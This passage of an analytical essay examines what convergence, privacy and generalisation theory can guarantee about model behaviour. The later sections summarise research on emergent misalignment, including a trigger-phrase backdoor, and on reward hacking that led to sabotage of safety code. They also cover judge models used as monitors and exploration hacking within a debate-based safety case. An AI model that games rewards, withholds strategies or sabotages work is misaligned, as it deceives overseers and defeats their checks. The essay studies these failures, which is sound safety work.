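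Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD Without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved that leakage can level off even for non-convex losses. They keep the bounded region but replace smoothness with a weaker condition, which limits the change in the gradient to a constant times the distance moved, raised to some power between 0 and 1. This condition rules out jumps in the gradient. Annamalai's loss violates it because it rounds the weight to the nearest ten, so its gradient jumps between weights of 234.9 and 235.1.

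The theorem for smooth losses shows how much the privacy guarantee weakens without convexity. One update can multiply the distance between two runs by at most a factor c. After k steps, an old difference may have grown by a factor of cᵏ, so the noise added at that step is only 1/c²ᵏ as effective at hiding it. The table sums this effectiveness over 100 steps, where 1 is the effectiveness of one step's noise against a difference that has not grown. The leakage from an old difference is inversely proportional to this sum.

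| Loss | Stretch per step, c | Masking from 100 steps of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, ημ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 325 |
| Convex | 1 | 100 |
| Smooth but non-convex, ηL = 0.01 | 1.01 | 43 |
| Smooth but non-convex, ηL = 2 | 3 | 0.125 |

In the third row, more steps would help only a little, because the sum can never exceed 50. The last row corresponds to the edge of stability, where the sharpness is about 2/η. There the theorem gives a worse guarantee than counting only the final step's noise. Chien and Li acknowledge that the constants for neural networks are large and list finding more practical bounds as an open problem.

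Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, had already dropped every condition on the loss, including the one on jumps. Their bound needs only clipping and a bounded region. It is compatible with Annamalai's counterexample because it depends on the region's width relative to the noise. With ε = 3 and a record sampled once in a thousand steps, δ levels off at roughly 0.001 if the region is about three standard deviations wide. If the region is a hundred standard deviations wide, which leaves room to store evidence in the higher digits, δ levels off at about 1 and the bound gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

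Cebere and colleagues consider it unrealistic to confine the weights of a large network to a bounded region. More recent work gives precise answers for simpler problems. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025), for example, derives formulas for the leakage from the last weights, several sets of weights or their average, but only for least squares, which is a convex problem. VaultGemma's ε does not depend on any of this, because the team used the standard calculation, which assumes that the attacker sees every step.

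### Sampling in the proof, shuffling in the program

The standard guarantee assumes nothing about the loss, but it requires the program to sample, clip and add noise exactly as described. Many programs instead shuffle the data and divide them into equal batches, because random access to a huge data set is slow and hardware works best with fixed batch sizes. Their developers still usually report the ε for Poisson sampling. Abadi and co-authors wrote in 2016 that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

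*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this can weaken privacy over one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ set to one in a million.

| Noise σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

In the first row, e^ε rises from about 7 to about 60,000. Shuffling barely improved on using the data in a fixed, known order, for which ε was about 11.00. When the data is shuffled, the attacker knows that the record is in exactly one batch, so the batches without it help to reveal which one. Poisson sampling draws each batch independently, so the other batches don't help in this way.

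Shuffling does little harm to Adam's convergence, but it can make a strong privacy guarantee nearly meaningless. The loss curve stays much the same, so nobody would notice from watching the training run.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the gap persists over several passes, and gave a practical way to close it by using Poisson sampling on large data sets. VaultGemma's team adapted their method, padding batches that were too small and cutting those that were too large. Padding made up less than 2 per cent of the data processed. Newer samplers assign records to steps at random in ways that are almost as easy to implement as shuffling. Even so, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) report in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations still shuffle and quote the privacy figure for Poisson sampling.

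Ertan and van Dijk also proved a lower limit on the noise a shuffled run needs. For one pass over the data in M steps, if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), an attacker can do substantially better than guessing. With 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23, and below it some attack has false-positive and false-negative rates that are both about 27 per cent or less, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same limit applies to Poisson sampling, up to a constant factor.

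Even the division by batch size can leak information. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof covers the noisy sum, but many programs then divide that sum by a number computed from the data. Dividing by a number fixed in advance is harmless post-processing. But if the divisor depends on the size of the data set, removing one record from 1,001 changes the scale of the noise by 0.1 per cent. An attacker who knows all the other records could detect this change in a model with 100 million weights, because that many samples of the noise are enough to measure its scale to within about 0.007 per cent. The researchers tested four published methods on small data sets, one step at a time, and all four leaked more than the usual guarantee allows. Three of them relied on Opacus, Meta's library for private training.

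### Auditing, and verified code

These tests are examples of privacy auditing, which checks a claim of differential privacy by experiment. The auditor runs the training program many times, adding a chosen record, called a canary, to the data in about half the runs. An attack then guesses from each output whether the canary was present. Suppose it guesses "present" in 40 per cent of the runs with the canary and 1 per cent of those without it. If δ is negligible, the definition of differential privacy then implies that ε is at least the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7. With enough runs to rule out chance, this result would disprove a claim that ε = 2.

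If the attack is right only 5 per cent of the time, the result is consistent with ε = 2 but doesn't confirm it, because a better attack might succeed. Auditors had typically used a mislabelled training example as the canary and checked the finished model's loss on it, which made the final weights look much safer than the standard bound implied. When Cebere and colleagues chose the gradient directly instead, much of that apparent safety disappeared. This kind of audit needs many training runs, so it wasn't feasible for VaultGemma, whose pretraining would have had to be repeated each time. The memorisation test on the finished model took far less computation, but it doesn't yield a value for ε.

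Formal verification can address some of the errors that audits look for. SampCert, a Lean library, contains programs that generate discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise, with proofs that each produces exactly the intended distribution. It works with whole numbers, which avoids the gap that floating-point arithmetic creates between a proof and a program. It also has verified versions of simple database queries, such as counts and histograms, but not of DP-SGD.

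Verifying DP-SGD would require proving that the program samples records independently, that no clipped gradient is longer than C after rounding, that the noise has the right distribution, and that the accountant adds up the steps correctly. This would be hard on a large distributed system, but these are all properties of the program, so no proof about the shape of the neural network's loss would be needed.

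## From a low training loss to behaviour

Even if we could prove that an optimiser reaches the lowest possible training loss, and not merely a stationary point, we would know only how well the model fits its training data. A program that stores every training example with its answer can fit the data just as well, but it is useless on a new input. To predict behaviour, we also need to know how well the model performs on new data from the same source, which of the many equally low-loss parameter settings training produced, how the model behaves in conditions the data did not cover, and whether the loss measured what its developers wanted.

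### New data from the same source

If someone chooses a model before seeing any data, its average loss on a sample is a fair estimate of its loss on new data. Training biases the estimate, because it picks weights that do well on those particular examples. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the resulting gap between the two losses. The classical method, uniform convergence, bounds the gap for every model that training could have picked.

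Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a bound of this kind in Lean. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one source and the loss never exceeds b in size. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

|training loss − expected loss| ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class. Each example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and each model gets a score, which is the average over the examples of its loss times the sign. R is the expected size of the largest score in the class.

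If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, then b = 1. With a million examples and 99 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.003, so an unlucky sample adds little to the bound. The complexity term can be far larger. If a network with two possible answers can fit any labels, some setting of its weights is wrong on exactly the examples with sign +1. About half the examples have that sign, so R is about 1/2 and the whole bound is about 1.003. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

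The formal proof also makes explicit some conditions that textbooks tend to leave implicit. The Lean theorem for real-valued weights assumes that the loss varies continuously with the weights, which excludes the error rate because it jumps when an answer flips. A second version, for classes with countably many models, drops this condition and so covers weights stored in a fixed number of bits. Both versions need a bounded loss, which rules out the usual loss for language models unless it is capped.

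Real networks have enough capacity to make the bound vacuous. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that SGD, with unchanged settings, perfectly fitted CIFAR-10 training images that had been given random labels. On new images, the error approached 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. With the correct labels, the same method produces useful classifiers. The convergence theorems for wide networks hold for almost any labels, so they cannot explain the difference.

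The random-label experiment counts against the idea that training only ever reaches a simple subset of the models a network can represent. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, training could not have fitted the random labels if only simple models were within reach.

Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) gave uniform convergence a further advantage by considering only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs on a given task, all with test error below some small ε. In their examples, the best possible uniform bound is still above 1 − ε. One example uses inputs that combine a clear signal with many noisy features. Reversing the noise in every training input gives another sample that was just as likely to occur. The trained classifier has partly memorised the noise, so it gets every reversed input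 wrong. Fresh inputs almost never resemble the reversed ones, so the test error is low, but a uniform bound must also hold for this classifier on the reversed sample. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), leaves open whether uniform convergence might work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which is standard for language models.

### Charging a model for its description

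Compression bounds give each model its own penalty, according to how briefly someone can describe it. Write every model as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. For one model fixed in advance, the probability that its training error is more than t below its expected error is at most exp(−2nt²). Allow a model with an L-bit description a failure probability of δ/2^L. In any such code, the values of 1/2^L add up to at most 1, so the probability that the bound fails for any model at all is at most δ. Solving for t gives

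expected error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With a million examples and 99 per cent confidence, a penalty of 0.1 allows a description of about 29,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. Writing out all the weights of a network with a billion 16-bit weights gives a penalty of about 74.

This bound gives a sensible result for random labels. A network that reproduces random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images must contain about 166,000 random bits, which no code can reliably shorten, so its penalty is at least about 1.07. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter description.

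Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues made this work for large language models in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). Although tokens in a text are not independent, given the preceding text, the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss averages zero, which is enough to prove a bound in which n is the number of tokens. To shorten the models' descriptions, they used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to two bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives bounds for two smaller models by another method.

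| Source | Model | Upper bound on loss, in bits per token | Loss from uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, two-bit weights | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B, two-bit weights | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 Small | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B | 13.60 | 17.97 |

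Every bound in the table beats uniform guessing, so none is vacuous, but that is a weak requirement. GPT-2 Small's measured loss was 7.37, about half its bound. The LLaMA2 results are much stronger, although the larger model has the worse guarantee because its description is about ten times as long, which outweighs its better fit to the text.

Lotfi and colleagues bound only the average loss a model would have if every context in the data stayed the same and a new next token were drawn for each. The bound doesn't cover new contexts, and a user's question is usually a new context. They estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is reasonable evidence that the quantity matters, but it doesn't extend the bound to new contexts.

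Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the penalty by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. In their worked example, with 20 training tokens and three bits per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 in the natural-log units used earlier, compared with a training loss of about 2. With a gap that large, the typical probability of the correct token could still fall to a sixth of its training value. Observed gaps are tiny, so most of the bound is slack. Finzi and colleagues add that the quality of a model's generated text may be more relevant than its loss on natural text.

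*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest descriptions of trained networks so far. Its method trains a teacher on real text and a student on text that the student generates itself. At each step the student produces candidate batches from a known random seed, the teacher picks one, and the student trains on it. The list of picks is enough to rebuild the student, and each pick takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. For models trained with the usual ratio of data to weights, the description takes roughly one bit per weight. Larger models need fewer bits per weight, so the guarantee improves with size.

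That guarantee covers only the student, just as the LLaMA2 bounds cover only the two-bit versions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that bounds for compressed models may not hold for the originals. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the original's error by using the fact that the original can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or where the two disagree. If the simpler model is wrong on at most 10 per cent of inputs and the two disagree on at most 5 per cent, the original is wrong on at most 15 per cent. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, and the method makes no assumptions about the optimiser.

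### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is easier to cover, because the description only has to contain the change to a base model fixed beforehand. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this for a model with 4 billion weights, trained on problems with automatically checkable answers. They trained a teacher without restrictions, then trained a student with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance.

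The result closest to a safety claim comes from *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). A judge is a model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. In one configuration, 80 bits are enough to describe the whole fine-tuning of a judge with 8 billion weights. On BeaverTails, a data set of about 300,000 labelled answers, the certified error rates of five judges ranged from 16.9 to 22.6 per cent. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights, gave test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, but took at least 0.8 million bits to describe. By the formula above, that length alone adds 96 percentage points to the certified error rate, so the certificate was vacuous.

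An 80-bit description adds only about one point to the certified error on this data set. Most of that error therefore comes from the judges' own mistakes, and a monitor that may misjudge one answer in five or six is weak protection by itself. The certificate also no longer holds if the monitored model, its instructions or the mix of prompts changes, and attackers change the prompts on purpose.

Developers who can spare some labelled data can more simply test the finished model on 10,000 examples that played no part in training or selection. The formula then no longer includes the description length. At 99 per cent confidence, the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, for a model of any size and without compression. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are scarce and that such a test gives little insight into why a model generalises. Those are good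 reasons to study compression bounds, but a held-out test is usually better evidence for a safety case that needs an error rate on familiar data.

### When the optimiser's theory helps

Unlike these bounds, stability bounds depend on how training found the weights. Hardt, Recht and Singer developed them for SGD in 2015, using the fact, also used in the privacy proofs, that a small enough gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two runs farther apart.

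Consider two runs whose training sets differ in one example out of n. At each step, the probability of drawing that example is 1/n. If gradients have length at most G, drawing it moves the runs apart by at most 2ηG, and no other step increases the distance. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the expected losses on any example differ by at most

2ηG²T/n

A model trained without an example therefore does almost as well on it as a model trained with it. The same expression also bounds the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data. With η = 0.1, G = 1, 10,000 steps and a million examples, the bound is 0.002. So a better theory of the optimiser can narrow this gap, and for convex losses it already has. For non-convex losses, a step can push the two models further apart, and the bound can grow rapidly with the number of steps.

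Differential privacy bounds the error on new data without requiring convexity, because it limits how much removing a record from the training set can raise the probability of an error on that record. The expected error rate on new records is therefore at most e^ε times the rate on training records, plus δ. If the training error is 5 per cent and δ is negligible, the expected error on new data is at most about 37 per cent when ε = 2 and about 5.5 per cent when ε = 0.1.

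### Many settings with the same loss

Two models can have the same loss on the training data and on new data from the same source, yet behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images but varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. They found similar variation in medical imaging when the pictures came from a type of camera missing from the training data. A theorem that all these runs reach the minimum training loss would not distinguish between the resulting models.

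Some theorems identify which low-loss solution an optimiser approaches. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry and colleagues studied a linear classifier with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct answer. If some weights classify every training example correctly, scaling them up brings the loss as close to zero as we like. The loss is convex but has no minimum, and infinitely many weight directions lead towards zero. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate always approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example.

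The trained classifier approaches the one in the theorem very slowly. The loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the error in the direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that error. A developer who stops training when the loss is tiny may still have a classifier some way from the one in the theorem.

Knowing the direction of the weights helps to predict a classifier's behaviour, including its errors. Suppose a classifier of medical scans has two inputs: how clearly a lesion shows, and a mark left by the scanner. In the training data, every diseased scan has the values 1 and 2, and every healthy one has −1 and −2, so either input alone is enough to classify them. Gradient descent from zero gives the mark twice the weight of the lesion, because that maximises the margin. Now suppose a diseased patient from another hospital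 has a scan with a lesion value of 1 and a mark value of −0.8. With weights of 1 and 2, the score is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the classifier labels the patient healthy.

Adam would have moved both weights by equal amounts, since it divides each gradient by its typical size. The resulting classifier would give this patient a score of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is positive and so the correct classification. Both optimisers drive the training loss towards zero, but the resulting classifiers give this patient different classifications. If the mark were −2, both would be wrong, and only a classifier that gave the mark less than half the weight of the lesion would be right.

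This is the gap that better theory about optimisers could narrow most, but the known results for deep networks are weaker. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2019 that, for a class of networks that includes ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient descent tends towards a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Meeting those conditions does not guarantee the maximum margin, just as a stationary point of a loss need not be its minimum. Even if we knew exactly which weights training produces, we would still have to work out how a network with those weights behaves.

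### Changed conditions

In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

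The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so no proof about how well training maximised that reward could show which one the agent would learn. A theorem about implicit bias might have predicted which goal the agent would pursue, but it could not have made the agent pursue the intended one. The failure did become less common when Langosco and colleagues changed the training data by putting the coin in random places in some of the levels.

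Fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose sample answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar unseen requests, so it generalised well to data from the same source. The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned by their criteria, for instance recommending harm or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

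The result is hard to explain by the insecure code alone. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on this version did not become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, the sample answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without the phrase would have seen little wrong.

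A convergence theorem for fine-tuning would guarantee a low loss on the sample answers for both the harmful version and the harmless control. A generalisation bound would extend that guarantee to similar coding requests. Neither would cover the questions about ruling the world, because the source of the training data contained nothing like them. To make a claim about such questions, a developer needs data on them or a well-supported reason why behaviour should carry over to them.

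### When the loss measures the wrong thing

Suppose a coding model is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded whenever a set of tests reports success. An honest attempt passes 70 per cent of the time, while a program that exits early with a success code passes every time but solves nothing. A model that has not discovered this trick gets an average reward of 0.7 and solves 70 per cent of the tasks, whereas a model that provably maximises the reward gets 1 and solves none of them.

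MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic measured a real case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew were open to cheating. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on all their measures of misalignment rose sharply, although nobody had trained it on those measures. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

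The researchers supplied the documents and chose vulnerable tasks, which made cheating more likely, so the 12 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary models. The experiment does show that behaviour can get worse while optimisation succeeds. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, even though the model cheated as much as before. As with the insecure code, what the model learned depended on the context of the rewarded behaviour as well as on the reward.

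The generalisation bound by Zhu and colleagues works for any score between fixed limits, even one not used in training. For database queries, they trained with a reward that also penalised malformed answers, then certified accuracy alone. A developer could likewise train on one set of tests and certify the model's results on a stricter set. But if the certified score counts the early exit as a success, the bound will correctly guarantee that the trick keeps working on new tasks.

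No convergence theorem can narrow this gap, because these theorems take the loss or reward as given. Proving that the coding model above converges to the global maximum would show that it cheats every time.

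## A safety case that rests on training convergence

One published safety case sketch depends on a claim that training converges. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how an AI company might argue that a research agent will not sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. They call it a sketch because many details are hypothetical and some of the evidence does not exist yet. They say it is the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results.

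The agent in the sketch is slightly better than people at AI research. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, and after about 12 hours it sends out something like a research paper that would have taken a person a week or two. Staff then reset the data centre.

### Training by debate

People may not be able to tell whether such an agent's answer is right. In debate training, a second AI system looks for flaws in the answer, a person judges the debate, and the training program rewards the winner at the loser's expense. To save the judge's time, the debaters break the disputed claim into smaller ones and debate only one. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

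A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure, for example by claiming that the product of two large primes is itself prime, even though a quick test shows both debaters that it is not. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to do that. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

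Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to keep a debater from gaining by this tactic. A prover, Alice, breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward and Bob loses the same amount. In the example with the primes, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the ranges, and Alice can gain very little because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

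### The four claims

Buhl and colleagues' argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do noticeably better with any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε, because the company continues to train the agent.
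4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is what UK AISI, the British government institute whose researchers wrote the sketch, calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a system will meet a specification if its training has enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human judgements. A developer then needs separate evidence that a real training run came close enough to the ideal one, which the first claim is meant to provide.

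The fourth claim converts an error rate into a number of harmful actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 5 per cent are wrong, we should expect about 50 bad ones. The case fails if 20 well-chosen bad actions are enough to sabotage a research project. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats errors as randomly distributed, while an advanced model might choose where to make them, so this assumption is a sensible precaution.

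To support the claim about equilibrium, a developer has to show that efficient equilibrium models exist, that training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is approximately global.

### Existence, proved by a descent that nobody can run

Some pair of models must be able to play at a global equilibrium, with Bob using at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. Buhl and colleagues expected prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to provide a proof of this. The July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper contains the main ingredients for such a proof.

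The result depends on how much errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion. Let s be a number such that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s times p. Suppose a conclusion rests on four subclaims. If it needs all four, s is 4, but if it still holds when a single one fails, s is 2. An argument with a small s is called stable.

In a debate d levels deep, an honest Alice can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/s^(d+1) if she can answer every subclaim that comes up. For any Alice, some Bob of limited size can hold her average reward to that amount times the proportion of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Lying therefore lowers Alice's reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that if nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice knows how to make, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions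 correctly at every approximate equilibrium. That supports the sketch's second claim, and the existence of a suitable Bob supports the first.

The proof that such a Bob exists uses gradient descent on a convex loss. Bob's estimate for q subclaims is a list of 2^q probabilities, one for each combination of true and false. The descent starts with all of them equal. Each step searches for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that tells Bob's estimates from the true answers with an advantage of at least δ, then adjusts the estimates to reduce that advantage. The loss at each step is the absolute value of an affine function of the estimates, so it is convex, and it is zero at the true answers.

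If the procedure is still running after T steps, its average loss is at least δ. A regret bound for convex losses limits that average to 3√(2^q)/√T, so T can be at most 9 × 2^q/δ². With four subclaims (q = 4) and δ = 0.1, the procedure must stop within 14,400 steps, at which point no test of this kind can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth.

Here the convexity hypothesis is exactly true, because the descent adjusts a list of probabilities rather than a network's weights. However, each step needs the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the algorithm "cannot be run". The algorithm shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not that training will find one.

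The size limit is also large, because it contains the factor s^(2(d+1))/ε², which is about 41 million for s = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.01. A real Bob might need far less, but the proof doesn't show that.

An earlier preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. A safety case that cited that version would have needed a new theorem and new evidence, because it would have had to establish a different kind of stability.

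### Local convergence, judged by diminishing returns

At a local equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing its weights slightly. As evidence that training has reached one, Buhl and colleagues would use diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look at least roughly reasonable.

This evidence is much less precise than the theorem requires. The guarantee of 1 − 5ε requires that neither debater can gain more than ε/s^(d+1) by switching to another policy. With s = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, that limit is about 0.00016, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth 1. If the reward typically varies by 0.1 from one debate to the next, it takes about 410,000 debates to measure the average that precisely. For arguments with s = 4, the limit is 0.0000024 and the number of debates is about 1.7 billion. Even after that many debates, the developer would know only what the current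 policies earn and still wouldn't know how much a better policy could gain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob is already close to his best response. They prove that some Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low reward, but a poorly trained Bob may let her get a high one.

A flat reward curve can also mean that hardly any learning took place. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, with larger commercial models standing in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration to make its probabilities match the judge's verdicts, and used reinforcement learning to update the prover at every fifth iteration.

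In the main experiment, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's policy hardly changed. In a sample debate from the model with 3 billion weights, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave all of them a probability near one half. Someone who looked only for diminishing returns could have concluded that training had converged. Buhl and colleagues' other check, that the outputs look reasonable, would have exposed the failure.

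Guan and Hou call the problem structural rather than merely a matter of scale, but their evidence for this is weak. They used small models and shallow debates, and their prover barely changed, so we can infer little about where a well-trained one would end up. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. They acknowledge that their results do not refute the theory, which assumes that the players reach an equilibrium and does not predict that small models will find it.

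### From a local equilibrium to a global one

Buhl and colleagues offer the least evidence for the claim that the local equilibrium is approximately global. They first need to show that training could find a global equilibrium in a realistic time. Their evidence for this is a result about Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. If the game is tabular, meaning we can list every strategy and payoff in a table, a computer can find an equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the table.

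They call this weak evidence and note that their game is not tabular. A debater choosing between two replies in each of 50 situations would have 2⁵⁰ strategies, about a million billion, and a language model has vastly more. The result concerns an algorithm that reads the table, whereas SGD learns only from the debates that take place. One defeater they leave open is that training might take far too long, because turning a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments could require enormous debate trees.

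The safety case also has to show that training is more likely to end at a global equilibrium than anywhere else. It treats exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that they won't be reinforced, as the main danger. It describes this view as mostly a hunch and leaves the evidence box blank. SGD could instead get stuck in a poor local minimum, as in the double well, and the safety case reports no good evidence against this. It sets aside a third possibility, gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own loss to steer its training, by assuming that the agent is not extremely superhuman.

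### Strategies that training never tries

Exploration can fail even without a local minimum. Suppose a debater can give two replies, one that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0.5, and a single weight w sets the probability of the better reply at p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The average reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, which rises with w everywhere. But its slope is 0.5p(1 − p), so if p starts at one in a million, the slope is only 0.0000005. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the debater needs about 20 million steps before it uses the better reply half the time. For most of that time, the reward curve looks flat, although the debater is earning only about half of the possible reward.

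In this example, only the starting point keeps p low. A model that understood its training could keep p low on purpose, for instance by never using a good counterargument so that people wouldn't find out about it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experiments in *Exploration Hacking* that this is a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models.

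Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. They don't know how to get such guarantees but list several ideas. A developer could estimate how much reward better exploration should find by drawing many answers from a trusted model and picking the best. Another model could learn to predict the returns from further exploration. Or the developer could freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

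This last test has a weakness. In the sketch, one agent learns to play both roles, so if it withholds strategies as Alice, it may also withhold them as Bob. A steady reward would then show that Bob did not use a better strategy, but not that none exists.

A developer who relies on exploration guarantees doesn't have to define scheming or detect a model's intentions, and only has to show that little reward is left to find. But these guarantees are useful only if the reward favours correct answers, since a model that explores thoroughly will also discover any way to cheat.

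### What continued training can guarantee

The agent keeps learning after deployment. Debates score its actions, and the company retrains it every k decisions so that it can adapt when the questions change. It may make mistakes between updates. Buhl and colleagues accept this because they consider the setting low-stakes, in the sense Paul Christiano defined in 2021. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, and T the number of decisions. They write that a perfect training objective could keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant times ρk√T.

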